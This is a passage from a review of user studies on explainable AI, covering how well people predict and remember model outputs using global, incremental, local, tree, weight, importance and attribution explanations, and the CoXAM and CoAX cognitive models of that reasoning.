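Someone might accept the AI's answer because they have learned that it is usually right or because they have given up checking, so greater reliance doesn't show whether they understand the model better or worse. It is also hard to look for a pattern across studies, because only one study in the survey's main table reported how complex its task was. Ziadeh and Knoche add that real datasets in fields such as healthcare can have hundreds of variables, far more than the twelve that count as "high" in these experiments.

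## What people remember when the explanation is taken away

An explanation can be easy to use on the screen but hard to remember. In the COGAM experiment, people answered most accurately with the most detailed charts in view, but found those charts the hardest to redraw from memory. People can also lose the benefit of an explanation once it is taken away. *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) describes an experiment in which people classified images alone, then with an AI's help, then alone again. All six groups were about as accurate in the last round as in the first.

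Those people were classifying images themselves, not predicting a model's output. Two experiments by the CoAX research group compared forward simulation with and without the explanation in view.

### One formula, two formulas, or one formula with changes

Bo, Hao and Lim (2024), in *Incremental XAI*, looked for an explanation that is detailed enough to be accurate but short enough to remember. Their AI model predicts house prices in King County, USA, and is too complex to show in full. The explanation approximates it with the same kind of formula as in the apartment-price experiments. The formula has an "adjustment" and four coefficients, here called factors, one each for the number of bathrooms, the living area, the building's quality grade and its age.

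The researchers compared four versions:

- The **global** explanation has one formula for all houses.
- The **subglobal** explanation has one formula for houses under 2,500 square feet and a separate one for larger houses.
- The **incremental** explanation has a formula for the smaller houses and a list of changes for the larger ones.
- The **local** explanation has a new formula for every house, which LIME produces.

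To keep the list of changes short, the software that fits the incremental explanation minimises

(sum of squared gaps between the formula's prices and the model's) + λ × (sum of the sizes of the changes)

where λ controls how much the changes count against the formula. A change that barely improves the fit shrinks to zero. Two of the five possible changes did so here:

| | Houses under 2,500 square feet | Change for larger houses |
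|---|---|---|
| Each bathroom | $25,000 | None |
| Each 1,000 square feet | $95,000 | +$120,000 |
| Each quality grade | $140,000 | None |
| Each year of age | $3,100 | +$760 |
| Adjustment | −$917,000 | −$371,000 |

Someone memorising the incremental explanation has eight numbers to learn, compared with five for the global one and ten for the subglobal one. The local explanation has five numbers per house, or 150 for the 30 houses each participant saw. The table compares these counts with the average gap between each explanation's estimate and the model's price.

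| Explanation | Numbers to remember | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 5 | $68,400 |
| Subglobal | 10 | $48,500 |
| Incremental | 8 | $53,800 |
| Local | 5 per house | $32,400 |

Remembering two fewer numbers than in the subglobal version reduces accuracy by about $5,000. The four explanations ranked in the same order when Bo and colleagues tested them on models of heart disease and of cars' fuel efficiency.

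The local explanation is the most accurate but the least useful to remember. For one 1,500-square-foot house, the model predicted $336,000. The local formula matched this to within 0.1 per cent, while the incremental formula gave $296,000. But the local factors imply that a larger living area and a higher quality grade both lower the price, so anyone who applied them to a very different house could be badly wrong.

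The number of factors is also an imperfect measure of how hard an explanation is to remember, because forgetting some factors matters more than forgetting others. For a house of 3,100 square feet, the change to the living-area factor adds $372,000 and the change to the adjustment subtracts $371,000. Someone who forgot both changes would get a price only $1,000 too low, but someone who forgot just the living-area change would get a price $372,000 too low.

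### What people remembered about house prices

Bo and colleagues recruited 160 people online and gave each person one type of explanation. Another 336 people failed the screening questions, so the results apply to people who could already read the explanations fairly well.

For each of the 30 houses, participants first saw only the attribute values and predicted both the formula's estimate and the model's price. They then saw the factors and the formula's estimate, and predicted the model's price again. Finally, they saw the model's actual price. After the last house, they typed in the factors from memory.

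The table shows the average errors in predicting the model's price.

| | Global | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation visible | $145,100 | $66,000 |
| Explanation hidden | $270,100 | $172,600 |

The global explanation has the fewest numbers to remember, but people who had it made the largest errors. Its less accurate formula explains only some of this. Judging by the formula's average gaps for small and large houses, people could have got within about $81,000 by copying its estimate from the screen. They may have tried to correct the estimate and made it worse.

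People with the subglobal or incremental explanation were also better at predicting the formula's own estimate from memory. Their average error was $134,200, compared with $231,600 for people with the global or local explanation. The researchers had expected the global formula to be the easiest to remember. Perhaps people trusted it less after seeing how often its estimates differed from the model's.

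In the direct test of memory, however, the type of explanation made no significant difference to how well people recalled most factors. The exception was the adjustment, where people with the incremental explanation made errors about $456,000 smaller than those with the global or local one.

There is little evidence that the incremental explanation is easier to remember than the subglobal one, although it was invented mainly for that purpose. The two did not differ significantly in recall, and people predicted the model's output about equally well with either. People's ratings of how helpful the explanations were and how easy the task was did not differ significantly either. Reducing ten numbers to eight may be too small a change to affect memory much. The best sign of an advantage is that, without the explanation in view, people who had seen the incremental or global explanation took an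 average of 46.8 seconds per house, compared with 55.7 seconds for the other two.

Bo and colleagues conclude that people with local explanations did not keep their understanding once the explanation was gone. This is too strong. Across all houses, these people predicted the model about as well from memory as those with the subglobal or incremental explanation. They did worse only on large houses, where the gap was about $105,000. (The paper prints $104,600 both as this gap and as one of the averages it compares, so the average is probably a mistake. It is also unclear whether the comparison group includes people with the global explanation.)

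The local factors kept changing, so people with local explanations had no fixed formula to memorise. They probably learned a lot from seeing the model's price after every house. Everyone else saw those prices too, and no group worked without explanations, so the experiment cannot show how much of people's later accuracy came from the explanations.

### Trees are easier to read than to recall

The second experiment is the 340-person study in *Rules or Weights?*, by Bin Rawshan and colleagues. Its weights were multipliers like the factors above. People in a hybrid condition sometimes saw weights and sometimes saw a decision tree. The weights and the tree stayed the same from case to case, so people could try to memorise them.

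Each person predicted the AI's output for 40 wines or mushrooms, with the explanation visible for some and hidden for others, and learned the right answer each time. The explanations matched the AI's output in 90 per cent of cases, so anyone who followed them perfectly would have scored about 90 per cent.

| | Explanation visible | Explanation hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, mushrooms | 78.7% | 63.9% |
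| Tree, wines | 74.8% | 63.9% |
| Weights, mushrooms | 65.6% | No significant difference |
| Weights, wines | No significant difference | 72.3% |

Hiding the tree lowered accuracy by 15 points for mushrooms and 11 for wines. Hiding the weights made no significant difference for either, and neither did hiding the explanation in the hybrid condition.

The best explanation therefore depended on both the data and the test. People did better with the tree than with weights on mushrooms when they could see the explanation, and better with weights on wines when they could not. Bin Rawshan and colleagues report only comparisons with p-values below 0.005, so there may be smaller differences in the other two cases. They suggest that the tree did better with mushrooms because the relationships in the mushroom data were less linear and because the mushroom tree had two fewer end points than the wine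 tree.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues also conclude that people can absorb weights more easily than rules. The wine results support this, since people scored 72.3 per cent from memory, well above chance. The mushroom results are less convincing because people scored only 65.6 per cent with the weights in front of them, so their scores may have had little room to fall when the weights were removed. As in the house-price experiment, every group had explanations and feedback, so some of what people knew could have come from the AI's answers alone.

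Reading a decision tree takes only simple comparisons, such as whether the alcohol is above 11 per cent. To follow the tree from memory, people have to recall the right attribute and the right cut-off at every step. If they have a 90 per cent chance of recalling each one (an invented figure), their chance of recalling all six over three steps is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent.

The researchers saw such mistakes in a smaller study of 24 students who thought aloud as they worked. One student compared a value with 0.56 when the cut-off was 0.72. Another could not always remember which attribute came next. An attribute can also appear twice in a tree with different cut-offs, which are easy to mix up.

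People can still use weights they remember poorly. One student in the same study predicted mainly by remembering that width counted in one direction and height in the other. Forgetting a third attribute would make such a prediction less reliable, but it would not send the person down the wrong branch, as it could with a decision tree.

Some other evidence suggests that people remember the direction of an effect better than the rest of an explanation. In *Influence of prior and task generated emotions on XAI explanation retention* (Richter, Schütze and colleagues, 2025), an animated character told 24 students how ten of their own characteristics affected its estimate of their willingness to take risks. The students later named the characteristics they remembered, then saw each one and said whether it had raised or lowered the estimate. The published statistical models imply about a 5 per cent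 chance of naming the characteristic used as a baseline, and about a 74 per cent chance of getting its direction right. But recognising a direction is an easier test, because guessing would be right half the time and common sense might also help. The chance of being named also varied between characteristics, and was about 54 per cent for gender.

### Three weights or six

*Rules or Weights?* uses the simple wine tree and complex mushroom tree mentioned earlier only as illustrations. In the experiment, both datasets had explanations of two sizes, so some people saw a simpler mushroom tree. The smaller explanations had three non-zero weights or a tree with two levels of questions, and the larger ones had six non-zero weights or a tree with three levels.

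The number of attributes an explanation covered had no significant effect on accuracy. The study is one of the more direct tests of whether an explanation should cover fewer attributes, because the AI model stayed the same, everyone could see all six attribute values, and the researchers chose cases so that every explanation agreed with the AI equally often.

However, they treat this as a side issue and do not publish the estimated effect or its margin of error. With two datasets, three kinds of explanation and two sizes, each combination had only about 28 people, so the study could easily have missed a difference of a few points. It also provides little evidence about explanations with more than six attributes.

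### Weighing accuracy against time

Bin Rawshan and colleagues built a simulated participant called CoXAM to explain these results. It chooses between reasoning strategies that the researchers had seen the 24 students use. There are three for forward simulation:

- **Approximate calculation** multiplies some of the attribute values by their weights and roughly adds up the results.
- **Rough weighing**, which the paper calls feature attribution, skips the arithmetic. It relies on a vague sense of which way each attribute pushes and how strongly, and adjusts this after each answer from the AI.
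- **Tree traversal** follows the decision tree, either on the screen or from memory.

CoXAM gives each strategy a value:

V = P − γT

P is the chance of a correct answer, T is the number of seconds the strategy takes, and γ is how much the person minds spending another second. When γ is 0.02, a person would accept a strategy that takes one second longer only if it raised their chance of being right by more than two percentage points.

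The time includes one second for each item read and two for each calculation, plus some time to decide. Deciding is slower and less reliable when attributes push in opposite directions. For the two strategies that use weights, CoXAM measures how clear the evidence is by dividing the size of the total by the sum of the sizes of its parts. For example, contributions of +5, +3 and −2 give 6/10 = 0.6, while +5, +3 and −7 give 1/15, or about 0.07, which makes the decision close to a coin toss.

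The table shows how each strategy performed in the simulations. These are CoXAM's results, not measurements of people.

| Simulated strategy | Wines, explanation visible | Wines, hidden | Mushrooms, visible | Mushrooms, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree traversal | 72.1%, 8.7 s | 65.5%, 8.3 s | 74.6%, 9.2 s | 63.2%, 8.9 s |
| Rough weighing | 75.5%, 11.2 s | 73.5%, 11.0 s | 49.4%, 11.2 s | 56.1%, 12.3 s |
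| Approximate calculation | 48.6%, 11.4 s | 49.1%, 9.4 s | 64.6%, 11.0 s | 60.9%, 10.7 s |

Suppose someone has learned both the weights and the tree for wines, and γ is 0.02 (an invented figure). When the explanations are visible, the tree has a value of 0.721 − 0.02 × 8.7 = 0.547, and rough weighing has a value of 0.755 − 0.02 × 11.2 = 0.531. The tree is less accurate, but its speed gives it the higher value. When the explanations are hidden, the values fall to 0.489 for the tree and 0.515 for rough weighing, so this person should switch to rough weighing.

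In simulations of the hybrid condition, CoXAM mostly used the tree for both datasets. For wines, this was because the tree was about two seconds faster than rough weighing, although rough weighing was slightly more accurate.

### What this implies for larger explanations

If an extra weight takes one second to read and two to multiply, using it adds a time penalty of 3γ. With γ at 0.01, the weight is worth using only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than three percentage points. CoXAM can leave attributes out, and in the simulations it used fewer when the time penalty was higher. This suggests that people given a long list of weights will use the few that matter most and skip the rest, so accuracy will level off as the list grows. Some of the students did dismiss attributes with small effects.

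A tree is different because the reader cannot skip a level. A larger tree need not take much longer to read, since a balanced tree with 16 end points requires only one more comparison than a tree with eight, but it should be harder to recall. CoXAM stores each part of an explanation as a separate memory that is easier to retrieve after frequent or recent use. Memories fade in a similar way in the CoAX model by Bin Rawshan and colleagues. People can practise a weight on every case, but a lower branch of a tree only when a case leads there. In a balanced tree with three levels of questions, each question at the bottom level would come up in about a quarter of cases.

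These are predictions, and the evidence for CoXAM is limited. Its average accuracy was within about two percentage points of people's across 12 conditions, but the researchers had fitted three settings to each person's answers on the same 40 cases. They did not test whether it could predict how well people would do with an explanation of a new size. For people given the mushroom tree, a much simpler model that follows the tree and sometimes guesses did slightly better on a measure that penalises extra settings.

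CoXAM also does not fully account for the difficulty of arithmetic. Bin Rawshan and colleagues say that approximate calculation did badly on wines because the numbers were larger and harder to work with. But in the published formulas, every calculation takes two seconds, and doubling all the contributions does not change the clarity of the evidence.

The apartment-price experiments are a harder test for this account. People who saw eight coefficients predicted the model's outputs less accurately than people who saw none, although they could have ignored the coefficients. Someone who always chose the strategy with the highest value would become less accurate only if the coefficients offered a shortcut whose time savings outweighed the extra mistakes. Otherwise, participants must have misjudged which strategy would work. CoXAM can also choose a poor strategy, because it learns to choose by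 practising on four other datasets, without information about how well each strategy will work on a new one.

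## The CoAX user study: importance and attribution displays compared

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan and colleagues tested weights that stayed the same for every wine. In the CoAX study, the same three researchers used explanations that change from case to case. Participants saw an importance display, an attribution display or no explanation, and predicted an AI model's output both with the explanation in view and without it.

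### How 20 students reasoned

The researchers began by asking 20 university students to think aloud while they made their predictions. Each student completed two sessions with different displays. Every student saw explanations in the second session, because a student without them might have used what they had learned from explanations in the first.

The researchers identified four reasoning strategies. To show how they differ, the table compares the wine from the start of this report with two wines that a student might remember. The remembered wines and all the bars are invented.

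| | New wine | Remembered wine A | Remembered wine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinegar taint | 0.38 g/L | 0.80 g/L | 0.37 g/L |
| Sulphur dioxide | 10 mg/L | 40 mg/L | 15 mg/L |
| Sulphates | 0.58 g/L | 0.45 g/L | 0.57 g/L |
| Alcohol | 12% | 11.5% | 8% |
| Importance bars | Alcohol by far the longest | Alcohol and vinegar taint similar | Alcohol by far the longest |
| Model's output | Type 2 (not yet revealed) | Type 2 | Type 1 |

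Some students focused on the same few attributes whatever the explanation showed, and looked for remembered wines with similar values. The researchers call this sensitive-features categorization. A student who always looks at vinegar taint would pick wine B as the closest match and wrongly answer Type 1. Students without an explanation used only this strategy.

Other students matched cases on the attributes that the explanation marked as important for the new wine (salient-features categorization). Here that attribute is alcohol, so the closest match is wine A and the answer is Type 2. The attributes they compared could change from one wine to the next.

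A third group added up the attributions (attribution sum). With an attribution display, they only had to judge which colour of bar had more influence in total, but with an importance display they had to work out from memory which type each feature supported. Suppose an importance display gives a new wine scores of 0.30 for alcohol, 0.05 for sulphates and 0.02 for sulphur dioxide. The wine's alcohol content is closest to that of wine A, so 0.30 counts towards Type 2. Its other two values are closest to those of wine B, so their total of 0.07 counts towards Type 1, and the answer is Type 2 because 0.30 is larger.

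Students who used the last strategy, importance categorization, mistakenly treated importance scores as attribute values. One student reasoned that a wine was Type 1 if vinegar taint was more important than alcohol. In the table, the new wine's bars look like those of wine B, so this strategy gives Type 1. But the alcohol bar is long for wine B because its alcohol is low, and long for the new wine because its alcohol is high.

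Twenty students are enough to show that people reason in these ways, but too few to show how common each way is. The researchers describe the list of four strategies as incomplete. For example, they thought someone might also match cases by their attribution scores, but none of the students did.

### The online experiment

For the main study, the researchers recruited 335 people through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Each person worked with one dataset and one type of explanation.

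| Dataset | Attributes | Source of the explanations | Accuracy of the AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | Age, years of education, married or not, sex, capital gain | LIME | 81% |
| Forest Cover | Elevation, angle, distance to water, distance to road, hillshade | SHAP | 88% |
| Wine Quality | Vinegar taint, sulphur dioxide, pH, sulphates, alcohol | LIME | 79% |

Participants completed two sessions with a break in between. Each session began with 10 training trials. People with explanations first predicted the model's output from the attribute values alone, then predicted it again with the explanation, and then saw the right answer. People without explanations made one prediction per case before seeing the answer.

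After training, everyone took two tests of 18 cases each, with no feedback. People with explanations could see them in one test but not the other, in random order. Each person gave 72 test answers over the two sessions.

The researchers excluded another 165 people who failed screening questions about the study's screens, so about two-thirds of those who tried passed. One question asked people to pick out the two attributes that mattered most, and another asked for two attributes that pushed the prediction towards Type 2. The results therefore apply to people who could already read the display. People who were shown no explanations couldn't be asked about them, so their screening may have been easier. If so, the groups with explanations may have contained more careful participants from the start.

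The groups also differed greatly in size. For every person without explanations, the researchers aimed for four with the importance display and two with the attribution display. They chose this ratio because they had found four strategies for the importance display, two for the attribution display and one for no explanations. This helped them study the strategies, but it left only about 48 people without explanations, or roughly 16 per dataset, so any estimate of how much explanations help depends on a small comparison group. The researchers say they varied the datasets and displays to test how widely their computer model of reasoning applied, rather than to compare the conditions directly.

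### Correctness with and without the explanation

The table gives the average correctness for each condition.

| | Adult Income | Forest Cover | Wine Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution display, visible in the test | 85.8% | 94.7% | 83.8% |
| Attribution display, hidden in the test | 79.7% | 56.6% | 66.7% |
| Importance display, visible in the test | 80.1% | 61.7% | 65.4% |
| Importance display, hidden in the test | 73.7% | 58.6% | 69.1% |
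| No explanation at any point | 68.4% | 58.0% | 61.3% |

People did best on all three datasets when they could see the attribution display. They were 17 to 37 percentage points more accurate than people who never had explanations, and the difference was significant every time.

People with the attribution display in view did better than people with the importance display. The gap was 33 points on Forest Cover and 18 on Wine Quality, both significant, and six on Adult Income, which was not significant. The researchers call this "marginally better", which is accurate for Adult Income but greatly understates the advantage on the other two.

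Much of that advantage came from participants reading the answer off the attribution display. On Forest Cover, correctness fell from 94.7 to 56.6 per cent when the display was removed, slightly below the score of people who had never seen an explanation. For this reason, Hase and Bansal had objected to testing people with the explanation in view.

People may have done better with the attribution display on Forest Cover than on the wine and income datasets partly because its scores came from SHAP and theirs came from LIME. Unlike SHAP scores, LIME scores need not add up to the model's output, so people could add up the bars correctly and still get the output wrong. But the datasets also cover different subjects, and the wine model is of a different kind from the other two, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the scoring method.

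### Why the importance display helped less

People who could see the importance display were more accurate than those without explanations on all three datasets, but the difference was significant only on Adult Income. Many people already have some idea of how education or age relates to income, which may have helped them fill in the directions the display left out. They are less likely to know how hillshade relates to the type of forest.

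An earlier experiment had an even worse result for importance displays. *LEAFAGE* (2018) showed members of the public an AI's predictions about houses, using three kinds of explanation and a condition with none. On a measure called "objective transparency", people did significantly worse with feature importance than in any other condition, including the one with no explanation. They found it hard to tell how a feature's importance related to the prediction. The CoAX results suggest that people struggle to use importance displays, but give no clear sign that the displays do harm.

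The CoAX importance display contained more information than most people seem to have used. It left out negative scores, so any attribute with a visible bar supported the prediction. Someone who knew which type an attribute favoured could therefore work out the prediction from that one bar, without adding anything up. For example, if high alcohol always pushes the model towards Type 2 and a strong wine has a visible alcohol bar, the model must have chosen Type 2, because alcohol would have had no bar if it had chosen Type 1.

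People had little reason to think of this. The tutorial described the bars as showing how important each attribute value was to the prediction, which does not suggest that a missing bar could mean the attribute pointed the other way. If more people had noticed the trick, correctness on Wine Quality would probably have been well above 65.4 per cent. The researchers blame the missing negative scores for people's less consistent reasoning. A sentence in the tutorial explaining what a visible bar means might have been an easy fix, but the researchers did not test one.

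### Did the learning last?

The researchers also conclude that explanations had a lasting benefit. They write that, in tests without explanations, people who had studied with either display "significantly outperformed" those who had never had one. They call this a general trend and note that the significant differences vary by dataset. The results in their appendix support the claim in only one of six comparisons.

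The appendix reports a Tukey test, which compares every pair of conditions and corrects for the greater risk of false positives when making many comparisons. Each condition has one or more letters, and two conditions differ significantly only if they share no letter. The table gives the letters for the three conditions relevant here.

| Tested without an explanation | Adult Income | Forest Cover | Wine Quality |
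|---|---|---|---|
| Studied with the attribution display | A, B | B | B, C |
| Studied with the importance display | B | B | B |
| Never had an explanation | B | B | C |

On Wine Quality, the importance group has a B and the group without explanations has a C, so the difference is significant. In every other case, the group that had studied explanations shares a letter with the group that had not. The differences in correctness, in percentage points, were as follows.

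| Compared with people who never had an explanation | Adult Income | Forest Cover | Wine Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied with the attribution display | +11.3 | −1.4 | +5.4 |
| Studied with the importance display | +5.3 | +0.6 | +7.8 (significant) |

The lack of significance does not rule out a benefit. With about 16 people per dataset in the comparison group, the study could easily have missed a real difference of five points, and even the 11-point gap on Adult Income was not significant. The results for incomes and wines all point in the same direction, so some lasting benefit there is plausible.

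On Forest Cover, all the groups scored between 56 and 59 per cent when no explanation was shown, so participants seem to have learned little about that model from the training trials. Perhaps its behaviour was too irregular to learn from so few cases. The researchers did not test this, but it would explain why the local scores helped so much with the case on the screen but not with the next one.

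Where people did better after studying explanations, the explanations may not be the only reason. During training, these people predicted each case twice, so they probably spent more time on it than people who predicted it once. A fairer comparison group would also have predicted each case twice, without seeing any explanations.

The order of the tests is another complication. Some people took the test with the explanation in view before the test without it. They got no feedback, but those with the attribution display could usually work out the model's answer from the bars, which gave them up to 18 more cases to learn from before the second test. People without explanations had no way to learn the model's answers during either test. Comparing people who took the tests in different orders would show how much this mattered.

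The results on wines also differ from those in *Rules or Weights?*, where hiding the weights made no significant difference to correctness. In CoAX, hiding the attribution display lowered correctness by 17 points. One likely reason is that the weights, unlike the attribution scores, never changed. But the two studies also used different models and different numbers of attributes, which may also explain the different results.

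### Which strategies the online participants used

Asking people how they reached each answer would have taken too long, so the researchers wrote a computer version of each strategy and checked which one best matched a person's 18 answers in a test. The percentages below are therefore estimates of how people reasoned.

When people could see the importance display, their answers best matched these strategies:

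| Strategy | Share, depending on the dataset |
|---|---|
| Adding up attributions | 37–39% |
| Fixing on a few attributes | 22–35% |
| Matching cases on the marked attributes | 18–37% |
| Misreading scores as attribute values | 3–7% |

The misreading the student described seems to have been rare. More people appear to have ignored the explanation, since they focused on a few attributes, a strategy that doesn't use it. The researchers call this under-reliance.

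When the attribution display was visible, everyone whose answers matched a strategy seemed to add up the bars. Once it was hidden, only 32 to 65 per cent still seemed to add up remembered influences, and the rest went back to relying on a few attributes. However, the researchers apparently gave the computer only one strategy to choose from when the display was visible, and only one when people had no explanation, so the perfect agreement in those conditions is weak evidence that people all reasoned alike.

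About 14 per cent of participants seemed to answer at random. The researchers left them out when comparing strategies but kept them in the overall averages. The share was almost the same in both sessions (14.3 and 14.0 per cent), so there is no sign that people gave up as the experiment went on.

Among people who could see the importance display, those who seemed to add up attributions were the most accurate on every dataset. They were significantly more accurate than those who seemed to fix on a few attributes. But this comparison is partly circular. Adding up attributions tends to give the right answer, so a person who was often right, for whatever reason, was more likely to be classified in that group. People also chose their own strategies, and those who reason well may choose better ones. Testing whether a strategy itself helps would require teaching it to some people and not to others.

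The researchers suggest tutorials that promote more reliable strategies, which would be a good way to test this. They also suggest prompting people to think about the attributes marked as important, but the evidence for that is weaker. Among people shown the importance display, those who seemed to match cases on those attributes were not significantly more accurate than those who ignored the explanation, on any of the three datasets.

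### The same number of attributes and training trials for everyone

Every participant in the CoAX user study saw five attributes and had 10 training trials in each session, so the study did not test whether people understand a model better when they study more cases or see fewer attributes. The differences in the results come from the type of display, whether it was visible during the test, and the dataset.

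Comparing the two sessions could still hint at the effect of practice, because everyone had completed twice as many training trials by the second test phase as by the first. However, the published averages combine the sessions, so they do not show whether correctness improved. Any improvement could also have come from getting used to the screens or from having already seen 36 test cases. A proper test would give separate groups different numbers of training trials and then the same test. The researchers instead used simulated participants to compare different numbers of training instances and different numbers of attributes.

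## The CoAX model of how people reason from examples

Bin Rawshan and colleagues turned the strategies they had heard from students into a computer model, also called CoAX, to create simulated participants. The model treats forward simulation as a memory task in which a person compares a new case with the old ones they can still recall.

### From stored cases to a prediction

The model stores each training instance together with the AI's output. The strength of each memory is called its activation, A, which falls over time:

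A = −λ ln(Δt)

Here Δt is the time since the person saw the case, ln is the natural logarithm and λ is the decay rate. If A is below a retrieval threshold, ρ, the case plays no part in the prediction. Otherwise, its similarity to the new case is

S = e^(−αd + A)

The distance d measures how much the two cases' attribute values differ. The sensitivity α controls how quickly similarity falls as that distance grows. Every recalled case then votes for its own label, with a weight equal to its similarity:

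P(Type 2) = (total S of recalled Type 2 cases) / (total S of all recalled cases)

The researchers set λ to 0.5 for everyone. This makes e^A equal to 1/√Δt, so a case four times as old gets half the weight.

Suppose that a person with a sensitivity of 25 can recall two wines. The older one is more like the new wine, but the other is much fresher in memory. (The distances and ages are invented.)

| | Older Type 1 wine | Newer Type 2 wine |
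|---|---|---|
| Distance, d | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Age, Δt | 100 | 4 |
| Weight for closeness, e^(−25d) | 0.287 | 0.082 |
| Activation, A | −2.30 | −0.69 |
| Weight for age, e^A | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Similarity, S | 0.0287 | 0.0410 |

The probability of answering Type 2 is 0.0410 / (0.0287 + 0.0410), or about 0.59. The newer wine influences the answer more, even though it is twice as far away. If memories did not fade, the person would answer Type 1 with a probability of 0.78.

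Small changes can reverse the result. If the person remembered a second Type 1 wine just like the first, Type 1 would become the more likely answer, with a probability of 0.58. Type 1 would also be more likely if the sensitivity were above about 32, because the extra distance would then outweigh the difference in age. A threshold of −2.0 would instead exclude the older wine, leaving Type 2 as the only possible answer.

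The published definition of distance is ambiguous. Bin Rawshan and colleagues call it a "normalized Euclidean distance", which involves a square root, but their formula for one of the strategies is the average squared difference, with no root. If each attribute is on a scale from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.05 means that the attributes typically differ by 0.05 under the first definition and by about 0.22 under the second. Anyone rebuilding the model would need to know which definition was used to fit the sensitivities.

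### Two older theories of memory

CoAX's fading memories come from instance-based learning theory, an account of how people make decisions from experience. In *Instance-Based Learning*, Gonzalez and Dutt (2011) describe an instance as a record of a situation, a decision and its outcome. The activation formula, with its usual decay rate of 0.5, comes from ACT-R, a broader computer model of human thinking.

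Gonzalez and Dutt tested the theory on choices between two buttons with unknown payoffs. In one choice, the first button pays $32 a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing, while the second always pays $3. The first pays slightly more on average. About 48 per cent of people chose it when they could read the odds, but only 20 to 24 per cent did when they had to learn them by pressing the buttons. In the theory, a rare payoff has little influence because people have seen it only a few times, or not recently. The button task had two versions, one with free practice and one in which every press counted. A single memory model predicted choices better than the best models designed separately for each version. This supports the general approach, but choosing a button is much simpler than comparing wines on several attributes.

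CoAX is close to the standard version of the theory, as set out in *SpeedyIBL* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2021). In that version, seeing a case again strengthens the memory of it, and random noise makes a memory easier to recall at some moments than at others. The standard version gives each memory the same weight as CoAX does if the person has seen each case once, there is no noise, and the parameter for random retrieval is 1. CoAX adds the hard threshold, although Gonzalez and Dutt describe an earlier model that had one.

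The voting rule comes from the Generalized Context Model, which the psychologist Robert Nosofsky published in 1986 to explain how people sort things into categories. *Prototype or Exemplar Representations in the 5/5 Category Learning Task* gives its distance between two cases, i and j, as

d = C × Σ wₖ |xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ|

The values of attribute k in the two cases are xᵢₖ and xⱼₖ, C is an overall sensitivity, and wₖ is the share of attention given to that attribute. The shares add up to 1, so a person might give 70 per cent of their attention to alcohol and 30 per cent to pH. CoAX instead gives equal weight to the chosen attributes and none to the others.

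Psychologists also use prototype models, in which people compare a new case with a typical member of each category rather than with stored cases. *Recency is sufficient for reconciling categorisation and memory* (2026) describes both kinds of model. With prototypes, a person would need to remember only a typical Type 1 wine and a typical Type 2 wine. Bin Rawshan and colleagues did not test this alternative, so even a good fit would not show that their participants stored individual wines.

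### How each strategy changes the calculation

The four strategies from the user study differ mainly in which information goes into these equations.

For people who fix on a few attributes, CoAX picks the attributes that best separate the two types among the stored cases. It ranks them by a t statistic:

t = |μ₁ − μ₂| / √(s₁²/N₁ + s₂²/N₂)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the attribute's averages in the stored Type 1 and Type 2 cases, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations (how widely the values spread), and N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of cases. A large t means the averages are far apart compared with the spread.

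Suppose a person has studied five wines of each type. The Type 1 wines average 9.5 per cent alcohol and the Type 2 wines 11.5 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The t statistic for alcohol is 2 / √(1/5 + 1/5), or about 3.2. If the average pH is 3.3 for one type and 3.2 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.15, the t statistic for pH is only about 1.1. Someone who attends to one of these two attributes would therefore choose alcohol. With so few cases, though, an irrelevant attribute can have the largest t statistic by chance.

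For people who match cases on the marked attributes, CoAX uses those with the highest importance scores for each case. It stores only those, so a person may remember the alcohol content of one wine and the sulphates of another. When the display is gone, they can compare a new wine with each old one only on the attributes they stored for the old one.

Adding up attributions requires a different equation:

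P(Type 2) = σ(ζ × Σ aᵣyᵣ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here aᵣ is the size of the score for attribute r, and yᵣ is +1 if the attribute supports Type 2 and −1 if it supports Type 1. The function σ turns the total into a probability, and ζ controls how strongly the answer depends on that total. An attribution display provides yᵣ, but with an importance display, CoAX infers it by recalling cases with similar values for each attribute.

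The importance scores from the last section were 0.30 for alcohol, which the person thinks supports Type 2, and 0.05 and 0.02 for two attributes that they think support Type 1. Subtracting the Type 1 scores from the Type 2 score gives a total of 0.23. With ζ at 2.83, its average fitted value, the probability of answering Type 2 is about 0.66. If the person misremembered alcohol as supporting Type 1, the total would be −0.37 and the probability would fall to 0.26.

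The answer also depends on the units of the scores. If the same bars stood for numbers ten times as large, the probability of Type 2 would be above 0.99, although the screen would look the same. LIME scores are usually in units of probability, while SHAP scores for models like the one used with Forest Cover are often in log-odds, which can be much larger. The researchers do not say whether they put the scores on a common scale. They also do not explain how the simulated person knows the sizes of the scores when the display is hidden, though presumably it has to remember them.

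For people who misread importance scores as attribute values, CoAX uses the same method as for people who focus on a few attributes, but replaces the values with the scores. The fifth option, guessing, gives each type a probability of 0.5.

### Fitting the settings to one person

The researchers fitted each strategy to a participant's 18 answers in a test by searching for the settings that made those answers most probable. Their software used the results from settings it had already tried to choose which to try next.

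The error measure is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's answer. In the example with two remembered wines, the error would be 0.53 if the person answered Type 2 and 0.89 if they answered Type 1. A model that guesses, giving both types equal probability, always has an error of 0.69.

The table shows the average fitted settings and the ranges that the software searched.

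| Strategy | Attributes attended to, k | Sensitivity to distance, α | Retrieval threshold, ρ | Sensitivity to scores, ζ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up attributions | 3.75 | | −2.57 | 2.83 |
| Fixing on a few attributes | 2.95 | 24.2 | −2.34 | |
| Matching cases on the marked attributes | 2.25 | 28.6 | −2.62 | |
| Misreading scores as attribute values | 2.77 | 31.4 | −2.28 | |
| *Range searched* | *1 to 4* | *1 to 40* | *−2.8 to −1.5* | *0.1 to 5* |

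CoAX's estimates are weak evidence of how many attributes people attend to. The estimates are usually two or three, or nearly four when people add up bars. The software could choose at most four, so the model rules out a person who considers all five attributes on the screen. Picking numbers from 1 to 4 at random would also give an average of 2.5, close to the results for three of the strategies. When Bin Rawshan and colleagues varied the settings in simulations, the number of attributes had no consistent effect on correctness. If the number makes little difference to the answers, it is hard to estimate from 18 of them.

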